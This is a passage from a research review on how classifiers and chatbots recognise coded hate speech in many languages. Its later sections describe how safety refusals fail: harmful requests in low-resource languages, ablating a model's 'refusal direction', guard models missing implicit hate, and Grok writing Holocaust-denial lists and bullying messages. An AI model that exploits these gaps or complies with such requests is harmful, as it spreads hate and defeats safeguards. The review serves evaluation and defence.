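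The results only partly support Srivastava's conclusion that models tuned on Indian content fall behind. Airavata came last without examples, but Indic-Gemma did slightly better than Llama, and with four similar examples Airavata came second to GPT-4o mini. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of tuning a model for India, because the models differ in size and in the older models they build on. Nemotron-4-Hindi, for instance, has four billion parameters and Gemma 2 has nine billion.

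Airavata's improvement may not come from a better understanding of Hindi either. Srivastava trained MuRIL, a small model for Indian languages, to group comments with the same label, then used it to find similar examples. Those examples will often have had the right label for the new comment, so a model could raise its score by copying their labels. That wouldn't work for a code too new to have labelled examples.

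Srivastava then fine-tuned Gemma 2 on about 10,400 comments. The resulting model, DweshVaani, classified 76.2% of the test comments correctly, compared with 73.3% for MuRIL. Some of its apparent errors are probably mistakes in the labels. For example, a comment about a husband and wife who quarrelled and made up was labelled as an attack on a religion.

A second version of the model also learned from explanations that GPT-4o mini had written for each label. Its accuracy was 60.7%, but it had one round of training instead of three, so the two versions' scores aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o mini was given each comment with its label and had to justify the label. When a commenter reported five attempts to convert them to Christianity, GPT-4o mini wrote that this could reflect a broader disdain for the religion. A model can produce a plausible hidden meaning for a comment that may not have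 one, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the model has decoded anything.

Srivastava also ran DweshVaani and MuRIL on HateCheckHIn, a set of short Hindi test sentences. The table gives the percentage that each model classified correctly.

| Type of sentence | DweshVaani | MuRIL |
|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group, in Devanagari | 85.3 | 97.1 |
| Open hatred of a group, in Latin letters | 56.7 | 65.0 |
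| English and Latin-script Hindi in one hateful sentence | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| Hate expressed with a slur, in Devanagari | 25.9 | 51.9 |
| Positive statement about a group | 83.3 | 20.0 |

MuRIL seems better at finding hate, but it misclassified four out of five positive statements. Much of its advantage therefore comes from a tendency to flag as hateful any sentence that names a religious group. The Hindi results in Multilingual HateCheck show a similar pattern.

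DweshVaani was more balanced, but it missed many openly hateful sentences in Latin letters. Mixing languages was less of a problem, perhaps because the mixed sentences used stronger words, such as "parasites". Each type has only 27 to 60 sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The result on slurs is the most relevant to coded hate. DweshVaani recognised only about a quarter of sentences such as "To me you are like a [slur]", where the hostility depends almost entirely on one word. A dog whistle also depends on a single expression, but one with an innocent meaning that hides the hostile one. DweshVaani would probably do no better on Hindi dog whistles unless its training comments included them.

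### Posts from an Indian social network

*Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* (Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty, 2025) describes IndoHateMix, a dataset of 11,725 posts in Hindi, English and mixtures of the two. The researchers collected the posts from Koo, an Indian microblogging platform, in December 2023 and January 2024. They used keywords such as "Pakistan" and "Khalistan" (the name of a proposed Sikh state) to find accounts likely to post hate, searched those accounts' followers for more, and then sampled posts and comments. These posts could contain codes the researchers didn't know, as could the German Telegram messages that Steffen and colleagues drew from selected channels.

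However, they deleted all emojis before labelling the posts, so the dataset can't be used to test whether models recognise emoji codes. Their hate label also covers more than hostility to a community. Annotators applied it to a post that complained about party leaders hugging someone and said a clever enemy was better than a stupid friend. A model can therefore score well by recognising insults against politicians, without recognising religious or ethnic codes.

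The table compares F1 scores, in per cent, on IndoHateMix and on ImplicitHate, a collection of English tweets from American extremist groups that includes open and implied hate. Singh and colleagues trained Llama and mBERT, an older multilingual model, on posts from the same dataset. They used GPT-4o mini and Google's Perspective filter without further training.

| Model | Hindi and English (IndoHateMix) | English (ImplicitHate) |
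|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 81 |
| mBERT | 77 | 76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72 | 70 |
| Perspective | 59 | 64 |

The language models did about as well on the Indian posts as on the English ones. The two datasets have different subjects and definitions of hate, so code-mixing may still make hate harder to detect. But the result is a reason not to assume a model will fail on a post simply because it mixes Hindi and English.

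Singh and colleagues also report that Llama was good at recognising indirect and sarcastic hate. They base this on a handful of posts that mBERT labelled wrongly and Llama labelled differently. Because there were only two possible labels, Llama had to be right on all of them. The examples show that Llama sometimes succeeds where mBERT fails, but not how often Llama misses such hate.

A Tamil specialist told Shahid and colleagues that in India the English word "shuttlecock" can be an insult for Muslim women who wear a burka. A test of how well models recognise coded hate would need examples like this. Feminist activists, gender experts and survivors of harassment helped the specialist's team label them.

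### Radical posts in Arabic

Posts by extremists should contain more coded language than ordinary abuse does. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) presents Counter, a dataset of radical content with 2,650 posts each in English and French and 2,499 in Arabic. Most of the English and French material is far-right, while most of the Arabic material is jihadist. De Kock and colleagues used the English and French posts to test the effect of further training on extremist forums.

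Each post has a label for how strongly it calls for action, on a scale of five levels. A second label places it in one of six classes:

- negative or neutral content
- radical views
- radical propaganda
- association with radical groups
- dehumanisation of others
- calls for action against others

Neither label records whether a post contains a coded term. Riabi and colleagues expected some codes, since they write that annotators need native-like knowledge of a language and culture to recognise puns such as "Klan Chowder", which combines clam chowder with the Ku Klux Klan. But a model can label a post correctly because of an open threat elsewhere in it, without recognising the code.

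Riabi and colleagues trained XLM-T, the small multilingual model used in several of the earlier studies, to grade calls for action. Its macro-F1 was 59.4% in Arabic, 64.6% in English and 65.7% in French. Training it on all three languages together, with a separate final layer for each, raised the score by three points in French and two in English, but by less than 0.1 in Arabic, possibly because the posts differ in ideology as well as language. English and French posts about immigration are unlikely to teach a model much jihadist vocabulary.

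The Arabic score is also harder to interpret because of how Riabi and colleagues checked the labels. A contractor labelled all the posts, then two linguists independently labelled the French posts and a large sample of the English ones. The table shows the annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa).

| Language | Radicalisation | Call for action |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| English | 0.26 | 0.13 |
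| Arabic | Not measured | Not measured |

The choice of annotator had a large effect on the scores. The model trained on the contractor's French labels scored 65.7% against the contractor's judgements, but only 52.6% on the same posts against the majority view of the contractor and the two linguists. The Arabic score could be just as sensitive to the choice of annotator, but measuring that would take more than one set of labels.

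Riabi and colleagues warn that new slang and coded language may make their dataset less useful over time. They released it in 2024, so it can't contain any coded language that jihadists have adopted since then.

### Arabic memes and dialects

Images can also carry codes, as the juice box does in German. *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2025) describes the models that won a competition on Arabic content. A combination of several trained models reached a macro-F1 of 72.1% at sorting texts into hope, hate or neither. For hateful memes, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on about 2,100 examples reached 79.6%.

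AlDahoul and Zaki also tested two ready-made safety classifiers on the memes, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service. Both had lower recall, especially OpenAI's, which supports hate detection only for text. An Arabic meme that relies on a coded image would have a good chance of getting past such a filter. However, the test covers hateful memes in general, and the researchers don't say how many contain a code.

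One of their prompts asked the model to identify the target, explain cultural references and list any slang before deciding. This comes close to decoding, but the score counted only the final answer, "hate" or "no hate". The trained Gemini model used a much shorter prompt without these steps. Its score therefore doesn't show how often it understood a reference that outsiders would miss.

AlDahoul and Zaki note that Arabic has six major groups of dialects. A code from one region may be unknown in another, and a model trained mainly on formal Arabic may struggle with both the dialect and the code. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to sort tweets from their multilingual dataset, *AfriHate*, into hateful, abusive and neutral. When given no examples, it had a macro-F1 of 73.8% in Algerian Arabic and 66.4% in Moroccan Arabic.

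These are among the better zero-shot scores in the collection, so the model can recognise general hate in a North African dialect. But the dataset has no separate labels for sectarian insults or jihadist terms, and none of the Arabic studies discussed here gives a score for either. A specialist who had worked at Meta told Shahid and colleagues that models may also wrongly associate the phrase "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") with violence if they are trained on Western media reports, which mention it mostly in connection with terrorism. People also use the phrase to express everyday joy and sorrow.

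### Swahili, Hausa and other African languages

The clearest example of changing codes comes from an interview, not a model test. An academic who studies Swahili told Shahid and colleagues that people used *madoadoa* ("spots") to spread hatred and violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election. The word likens members of other ethnic groups to blemishes. By the 2022 election, the academic said, agitators had adopted *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do") from a popular song. A lexicon from the first election would have missed the second expression, and outsiders might have taken it for a quotation from the song. The academic couldn't study the change systematically because platforms had restricted access to old and recent posts.

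Muhammad and colleagues asked native speakers who knew the local culture to label tweets in 15 African languages. Three or four people judged most tweets, and agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. To find hateful tweets, the team collected keywords from native speakers and existing lexicons. They also contacted social media influencers, who asked their followers to submit hateful or abusive words anonymously. This is a practical way to collect terms that researchers don't know, but the tweet labels don't distinguish coded terms from open insults.

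The Hausa tweets show why local knowledge matters. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a native speaker from the north may mistake the insult for a friendly greeting. This is ordinary abuse with no particular link to extremists, but as with a dog whistle, the right label depends on who is speaking and where.

Most Hausa tweets in a first sample were neutral because many keywords also had harmless uses. The team therefore asked annotators to pick out tweets that were likely to be hateful or abusive before the main round of labelling. This produced more hateful examples, but it probably also removed many tweets that used words like *aboki* in a friendly way, which are the ones most needed to test whether models can tell harmless uses from hateful ones.

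The table shows results for seven of the languages, in per cent. The macro-F1 scores cover all three classes, and the last two columns give the F1 for hateful tweets alone. AfroXLMR-76L is a smaller model that Muhammad and colleagues trained on the tweets from all 15 languages.

| Language | GPT-4o, no examples (macro-F1) | GPT-4o, 20 examples (macro-F1) | GPT-4o, 20 examples (hate only) | AfroXLMR-76L (hate only) |
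|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 73.7 | 84.6 | 80.5 | 88.3 |
| Algerian Arabic | 73.8 | 78.7 | 71.4 | 56.0 |
| Yoruba | 75.2 | 77.1 | 53.0 | 11.8 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 66.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| Xhosa | 58.9 | 66.1 | 38.5 | 72.0 |
| Hausa | 56.9 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 72.8 |
| Tigrinya | 45.8 | 59.6 | 64.4 | 85.0 |

Without examples, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 45.8% in Tigrinya to 75.2% in Yoruba, so a single figure for "African languages" would be misleading. The overall score for one language can also be misleading. With 20 examples, GPT-4o's macro-F1 in Yoruba was 77.1%, but its F1 was only 53.0% on hateful tweets and much higher on abusive and neutral ones.

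In Hausa, Xhosa and Tigrinya, the smaller trained model scored far higher than GPT-4o on hateful tweets. Annotators often disagreed about the Tigrinya tweets, but the trained model still reached an F1 of 85.0%, which suggests that unclear labels don't fully explain GPT-4o's difficulties in that language. Training helped much less in Yoruba, where the whole dataset has only 150 hateful tweets. Collecting enough examples of a rare coded term would be even harder.

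Open models improved sharply with a few examples. With five examples, average macro-F1 across the 15 languages rose from 37.0% to 57.4% for Gemma 2 27B and from 37.2% to 55.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. Five tweets are too few to teach a model much Hausa or Zulu slang, so the models more likely learned where the annotators drew the line between abuse and hate. A similar improvement on codes would require examples that explain the codes.

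All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The differences between languages could also have changed, since developers may have added far more text in some languages than in others.

### Russian before and after the invasion of Ukraine

The Russian evidence on hate speech is older. Zueva and colleagues published their experiments in 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before today's language models.

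One remedy for false alarms was to hide a list of words for often abused groups during training. Used alone, it lowered the classifier's F1 on VK comments from 71% to 65% and barely improved the measure of unintended bias, from 0.60 to 0.61, where 1 is best. Adding 25,000 artificial comments and also training the classifier to identify the type of group mentioned raised F1 to 78% and the bias measure to 0.68.

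Zueva and colleagues generated the artificial comments with a language model trained on news, fairy tales and literature. They gave it a word from their list and assumed that it would continue with harmless text. For *evrei* ("Jew"), this gives the classifier useful examples of ordinary mentions. For *chekh*, which can mean a Czech or be an insult for a Chechen, the language model would probably produce sentences about Czechs. The classifier might then flag fewer harmless comments but miss more insults. Zueva and colleagues don't report separate results for *chekh*, so this is a guess.

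They also tested their methods on a small collection of abusive comments from 2018 in mixed Russian and Ukrainian. Combining all the methods raised F1 by only about one point, to 73%. They suggest that differences between the languages limited the gain. A moderation system for Russian may therefore need separate testing on posts that mix in Ukrainian, even for open abuse.

The war has since produced new vocabulary. *SLURG* (2025), a study of artificially generated online arguments, gives examples from English-language posts on Reddit and 4chan. Users write "ruZZian" for "Russian", with the letter Z that Russian forces paint on their vehicles, and "putler" for Vladimir Putin, which merges his name with Hitler's. They want readers to notice these changes, even though the words look like disguised spellings. A program that changes "ruZZian" back to "Russian" would therefore remove the political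 message.

Such words are also difficult to label as hate. *SLURG* describes "ruZZian" as an expression of disapproval of the Russian government, but a writer can also direct it at Russians in general. A test would have to include both uses, as well as Russian speakers' insults for Ukrainians. The English examples have no recognition scores, and they can't replace a test in Russian.

A model adapted to the region may not recognise such vocabulary any better. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) gives a reason for caution, although it tested responses to Russian disinformation and not hate speech. Of the open models it compared, one adapted for Ukrainian was the least resistant to disinformation in Russian, while one adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly. The study attributes the results mainly to the models' training texts, the languages they cover and the form of the prompt. A model adapted for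 Ukrainian may have learned too little from Russian posts to recognise a claim or an insult in them.

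## Why does coded language get past refusals learned from explicit English examples?

A chatbot that declines to write a birthday tribute to Hitler may still write a cheerful caption for a plate of egg dumplings on 20 April. It may not recognise the caption as a tribute, or it may recognise the tribute and write it anyway. The user gets the same caption either way, so a developer can't tell what went wrong from a test that only counts harmful answers.

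### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, and developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests with suitable answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

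Explicit examples show a model which requests to refuse, but not necessarily what makes those requests harmful. Suppose every hateful request in the training data contains a slur or an open threat. "Refuse hateful purposes" and "refuse hateful wording" would then fit the examples equally well. A model that learned the wording rule would help an extremist whose coded request has a hateful purpose but friendly wording, and would refuse a teacher who quotes a slur to ask what it means. Real training data is more varied, so most models probably learn something in between.

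Most of the examples that models learn refusals from are also in English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. It found that models were generally safer in English than in other languages, and criticised developers for assuming that safety training in English will carry over.

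### Four steps from a request to an answer

In an invented example, pupils at a German school use *Blumen gießen* ("watering the flowers") as code for a water fight in the corridor. Openly worded English examples have taught the school's chatbot to decline requests for help with water fights. It may not refuse when a pupil asks in German for a cheerful invitation to *Blumen gießen* during Friday's long break, with a reminder to bring dry clothes.

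| Step | What the chatbot should do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read the term | Identify the words *Blumen gießen* | An altered spelling or unfamiliar script makes the words unrecognisable |
| Recover the hidden meaning | Connect the phrase with water fights | It has never learned the code, or gardening seems more likely |
| Judge the purpose | Conclude that the pupil is organising a fight | It takes the request for a joke or a question about slang |
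| Decline or answer | Decline | It writes the invitation anyway |

The chatbot can't just refuse every request that contains the phrase, because it should still answer a caretaker who wants a rota for watering the flowers or a teacher who wants to know why pupils keep talking about them.

A model doesn't necessarily work through these steps in order, but separating them helps locate an error. Suppose the chatbot reads the term correctly in 95% of cases, recovers the meaning in 60% of those, judges the purpose correctly in 90% of those, and declines in 95% of the cases that are left. It will decline 48.7% of the coded invitations (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95). If the school trained it to decline every time it recognised a water fight, the figure would rise only to 51.3%. If it instead recovered the meaning 90% of the time, the figure would rise to 73.1%.

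A tester can narrow down the cause by also asking the chatbot what the phrase means at this school. If the chatbot explains the phrase correctly but still writes the invitation, a lack of knowledge isn't the cause. Most published tests cover only one or two of the four steps.

### Refusal in other languages

If refusal training worked only in English, a German extremist could make an open request in German and wouldn't need a code. Wang and colleagues tested this by machine-translating 572 openly harmful English requests into 13 languages. The table shows, for seven of the languages, the percentage of requests that three small open models from 2024 did not refuse.

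| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The models' refusals carried over well to German, French and Russian, so if a German dog whistle gets past one of them, the language alone is unlikely to be the main reason. In Yoruba, the models answered most of the explicit requests, so users would hardly need coded language.

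Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Removing the English refusal direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests in the other languages tested, too. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai requests had much the same effect. The models therefore seem to use the same refusal mechanism across these languages. But the activations for harmful and harmless requests were often less clearly separated outside English, which could explain why the mechanism doesn't always lead to a refusal.

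Yoruba was the only language in the study with very few digital resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction reduced the failure rate to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Refusal learned in English carries over to other languages to different degrees, and Belarusian may benefit from its similarity to Russian.

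These percentages overstate how often the model gave harmful help, because they count every answer that isn't a refusal, including confused ones. The rate of successful attacks, measured separately, was only 16% in Belarusian. Ivanova, who checked the translations, is fluent in Russian and has a background in Turkish and Farsi, but may have missed some errors in the Bashkir and Tajik requests.

### Recognising harm without refusing

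In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) asked whether models miss the harm in such requests or detect it without refusing. They tested three small open models in 23 languages, grouped by each language's share of a large collection of web text.

| Group | Examples | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | English, German, French, Russian, Chinese | 87.9% |
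| Medium-resource | Arabic, Hindi, Persian | 78.9% |
| Low-resource | Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba | 43.9% |

Aziz and colleagues used activations from the high-resource languages to calculate a harmfulness score for each request. The scores usually ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, even in languages where the models rarely refused. But harmful requests tended to score lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

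Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 5 for harmfulness, and that harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, while harmless ones average 2 and 1. The scores still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in Swahili, but most of the harmful ones score below 5, so the model answers them.

This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English, because the two groups can move closer together and still be mostly in the right order. Aziz and colleagues also found that strengthening the harmfulness signal did not make the models refuse every harmful request, and that the causes varied by model, so a low harmfulness score is only part of the explanation for missed refusals.

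All three studies used translated requests that stated their harmful purpose openly. With a dog whistle, the model may miss the meaning. If a chatbot reads *Blumen gießen* as gardening, for example, its activations may contain no sign of a water fight. The term "action failures", from the title of Aziz and colleagues' paper, therefore shouldn't be applied to dog whistles.

### Too few examples in other languages

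The differences between languages could arise because models are trained on too few non-English safety examples, but languages with few safety examples usually have little ordinary text too. A model may fail to refuse in Bashkir because its training included too few refusals or because it processes the language poorly.

Some training experiments give more direct evidence. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety training data from high-resource languages helps, but its effect doesn't reliably reach other languages unless developers add examples in those languages. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) found that an older version of ChatGPT gave more unsafe answers in every non-English language tested than in English, and suggested OpenAI's mostly English safety work as one possible reason.

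*CultureGuard* (2025) describes a method for adapting an English safety dataset to eight languages, including Arabic, German, Hindi and Chinese. A dataset made this way, like a translated lexicon, is unlikely to contain local codes such as 444.

*TWGuard*, a Taiwanese study by Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), tested guard models on 665 local prompts. These were drawn from questions that people in Taiwan had put to a chatbot or posted on a gossip forum, and included some generated variants. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts, or 43.6%.

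About 69% of the prompts Llama Guard missed used a rhetorical question format from Taiwanese internet slang. One example is the question of how many more years it will take for gay people to die out now that they can marry. It is worded as a request for information, but the writer is expressing a wish. The hate is implicit and relies on an ordinary local style of joking, with no secret vocabulary. Chu and colleagues don't report how many questions in this format Llama Guard caught, so we can't conclude from the 69% that the format caused the misses.

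After further training on 16,267 local prompts, the same model caught 94.0% of the unsafe prompts, up from 56.4%, and raised fewer false alarms. Its original failures were therefore at least partly due to a lack of suitable examples. But the training and test prompts came from the same sources, and automated toxicity filters had chosen which of the original prompts human annotators would read. A dog whistle that those filters missed could have entered the data labelled as safe, and training on it would teach the guard model to let the code through.

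### Refusal tied to surface wording

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that automated safety systems judge harm largely by how a text looks. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds such systems. The team tested a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models in eleven languages, using sentences from Multilingual HateCheck and its English original. Some sentences were implicitly hateful, with no slurs or swear words, and others were harmless but looked similar to hateful ones. None of the hateful sentences tested dog whistles specifically.

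The table shows results for the two larger guard models, in per cent.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6 | 26.2 | 0.7 | 60.7 |
| German | 15.9 | 31.0 | 5.5 | 65.4 |
| French | 12.1 | 30.3 | 5.0 | 63.0 |
| Mandarin | 24.3 | 23.0 | 5.7 | 61.2 |
| Arabic | 63.4 | 28.7 | 15.9 | 69.0 |
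| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1 | 19.9 | 40.0 | 56.7 |

PolyGuard missed almost none of the implicit hate in English, but it also flagged 60.7% of the harmless sentences. It may have caught much of the hate because it tends to flag negative sentences that mention a minority.

Sabadin and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a model gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. PolyGuard reached 87% in English and 77% in German, but only 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi. Native speakers who labelled the same sentences had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so the sentences weren't too ambiguous for people to classify.

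A larger model helped much more in some languages than in others. Between the 0.6B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard, the ranking score rose from 59% to 78% in German but only from 55% to 59% in Arabic, and it stayed at 54% in Hindi. Current models may do better, but a larger model may still not help every language equally.

Reliance on surface wording plausibly explains many of the errors, especially the harmless sentences that the models flagged, but it doesn't explain everything. PolyGuard scored 87% in English, far above chance, so it must use more than hostile words. In Arabic and Hindi, it may extract too little of a sentence's meaning to identify the sentence's purpose. The guard models were also tested outside their intended task. Their developers built them to screen requests to chatbots, and a chatbot may need to treat a quoted insult more cautiously than a social network does.

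*Lost in Localization* (2025) found a similar pattern in regional varieties of language. Guard models gave keywords too much weight relative to what speakers meant, and they had trouble telling literal threats from local exaggeration. Such a model could flag a harmless joke about killing someone while letting through a coded threat with no violent words.

### Hidden meanings that models don't learn or don't choose

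If developers remove hateful websites from a model's training text, they may also remove the posts from which it could learn a code. Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026), in *Beyond English and Evasion*, write that Chinese underground slang is opaque to models with too little exposure to it, but they didn't test any models.

The effect of filtering training data probably depends on how developers do it. Excluding a whole extremist forum removes its codes along with its slurs. A filter that removes individual toxic posts may leave many coded ones, since Google's Perspective gave English dog whistles lower toxicity scores than the ordinary names for the same groups. News articles and official brochures that explain codes may also survive. GPT-3 could explain many English dog whistles, so filtering can't have removed all the relevant text.

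A proper test of this explanation would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included extremist posts. The closest evidence comes from de Kock and colleagues. Their further training on extremist forums improved results in English, but they didn't test it on coded language alone.

Even a model that has learned a code may choose the ordinary meaning because that meaning is much more common. Suppose only one in 1,000 German uses of *Blumen gießen* refers to a water fight, and a reminder to bring dry clothes is 50 times as likely in an invitation to a water fight as in one to a gardening session. The odds of a water fight are then 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. Gardening is still the better guess unless the model has stronger clues, such as a mention of the corridor.

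GPT-4o-mini read "Swedes" literally in a French comment about prices, which fits this explanation, but the model may not have known the code. Frequency can't explain every error. Llama 3.3 expanded Stormfront's "KLASP" incorrectly, even though the term has no common ordinary meaning to compete with the coded one. To measure the effect of frequency, researchers would need to choose codes that a model can explain when asked, then compare how it handles the ones whose ordinary meanings are common and the ones whose ordinary meanings are rare.

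### Knowing a code without using it

GPT-3 explained English dog whistles far more often after a hint, so it evidently had knowledge that it didn't use without one.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six newer models (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama) in more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that, on average, the models did best at answering survey questions and worst at summarising documents. Some summaries presented arguments for hateful theories, such as the claim that Jews control the financial system, without objection or warning.

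One explanation is that a survey question prompts a model to judge a claim, while a summary request prompts it to repeat what the document says. A model could likewise repeat a coded term from a document without judging it. But ADL measured whether models identified and countered harmful claims, many of them openly stated, and did not separately score whether models understood coded terms. A summary without criticism may also be accurate, even if ADL considers it inadequate. The announcement doesn't state the languages of the chats, so the results don't show how models handle non-English codes.

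*Grok* (2026), a report by the German youth-protection centre jugendschutz.net, gives another example from tests of xAI's chatbot. The centre asked Grok about a drawing from an antisemitic account on X, in which a character in concentration camp clothing kisses an SS officer. Grok called the picture "a playful invitation to a similar fantasy". But when asked whether X allowed such content, it said the content broke the platform's rules, especially those on hateful conduct and trivialising genocide.

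Grok could therefore link the picture to hate and genocide, but it didn't when describing the picture. The officer wore a swastika armband, so this wasn't a failure to decode a hidden symbol. The account's name also contained two lightning bolts, a code for the SS, but jugendschutz.net doesn't report whether Grok explained them. A single exchange can't show how often this happens, and the report doesn't state the language of the prompts.

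### Recognising a request and complying anyway

Most of jugendschutz.net's tests used explicit requests, so they measure Grok's compliance more than its ability to decode coded language. In August 2025, Grok declined to list social media posts that questioned the Holocaust, on the grounds that a list could amplify harmful narratives. In early 2026, it answered the same request with 20 posts that denied or played down the Holocaust.

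Grok identified these posts as "denial rhetoric", so better decoding would not have prevented this answer. jugendschutz.net concludes that the chatbot's rules had apparently become less strict, although it could observe only the answers, not any changes to the rules.

Chatbots also differ in which requests they refuse. When jugendschutz.net gave Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini the same request for messages to bully classmates, Grok wrote them and the other two refused. If a chatbot fulfils a request in plain language, its answer to a coded version does not show whether it understood the code. A test of coded requests should therefore include plain-language versions, with a separate analysis of the requests that the model refuses in plain language.

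The operator of a guard model can make part of this decision. Qwen3Guard labels texts as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator chooses whether to block the controversial ones. In Chu and colleagues' Taiwanese test, blocking them made Qwen3Guard more competitive overall but tripled its false-positive rate. With this setting, 18 of its 21 false alarms concerned politics, including a request for a neutral speech by Taiwan's president about the war in Ukraine.

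### What safety tests measure

Of the studies Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, 33 evaluated only the model's answer, three only the user's request, and two both. Evaluating only the answer can show that the model wrote the water-fight invitation, but not whether it recognized the code. Many test sets are also machine-translated from English, which can change the meaning of the requests and miss local risks.

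Chinese tests have a somewhat different gap. According to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), they mostly measure whether a model recognises a risk or refuses, and less often whether its answer fully or partly complies. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers but have rarely checked how accurately these judges assess disguised Chinese. If the judge also reads *Blumen gießen* as gardening, it will record the invitation as a harmless answer, and the chatbot will look safer than it is.

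Zaghouani and colleagues created ChiSafe-PAS, a Chinese test set of 1,897 prompts about self-harm and violence, drugs, fraud and political satire. Many use disguised spelling, slang or indirect wording. Annotators have fully labelled 1,544 prompts. A model should refuse 844 of these, redirect the user in 587 (to professional support, for example), and answer 113 normally. In one harmless prompt, someone says that punching a pillow relaxes them and writes part of the word "pillow" in Latin letters. A model that treats any unusual spelling as suspicious would get this prompt wrong.

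Zaghouani and colleagues expect English safety training to carry over poorly to disguised Chinese, but their dataset, ChiSafe-PAS, can't confirm this until models are tested on it, which they haven't yet done. The dataset also doesn't cover hate speech. One native speaker wrote all the prompts, and a second person reviewed the labels instead of assigning them independently, so the team couldn't measure agreement between annotators.

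The choice of prompts also makes some scores easy to misread. Refusal is the correct response to all 501 drug prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on them without decoding any terms. It would also be right on 54.7% of the labelled prompts overall.

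## What improves recognition, and at what cost?

To get a model to recognise more coded hate, a developer can give it a definition of hate, a list of the ways people hide meanings, an explanation of the particular term, or fresh search results about the term, or can train the model further. These remedies correct different faults. A definition of racism won't teach a model what *Suédois* means on French forums, but a model that has learned a code and doesn't apply it may need only a hint.

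### A written definition

Defining dog whistles in the prompt helped GPT-3, but defining the kind of hate to look for has helped less consistently. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 English tweets from Jikeli and colleagues' collection. About 17% of the tweets are antisemitic, and the labels don't separate coded from open antisemitism.

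The baseline prompt asked for a classification without defining antisemitism. Adding the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition left most models' performance unchanged or slightly worse. Adding the Alliance's examples as well, such as the myth that Jews control the media, helped most models but not Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 24B.

Patel and colleagues then wrote a longer prompt, Guided-CoT, which takes the model through five steps ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", or step-by-step reasoning):

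1. Split the tweet into parts.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, quotation and coded language.
3. Ask whether the writer is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the tweet with the definition and its examples.
5. Judge the writer's attitude to Jews.

This prompt improved F1 for all eight models. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 66% by majority vote over 30 classifications of each tweet, compared with 57% when it had only the definition and examples. When Patel and colleagues removed the steps one at a time, the second, third and fifth mattered most, and most models may have done better without the fourth. The questions about the writer's purpose therefore seem to have helped more than the reminder to apply the definition.

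Other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 22,000 labelled examples and tested it on 6,941 of the tweets. The table compares its percentage scores for antisemitic tweets with those of Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 62 | 80 | 70 |
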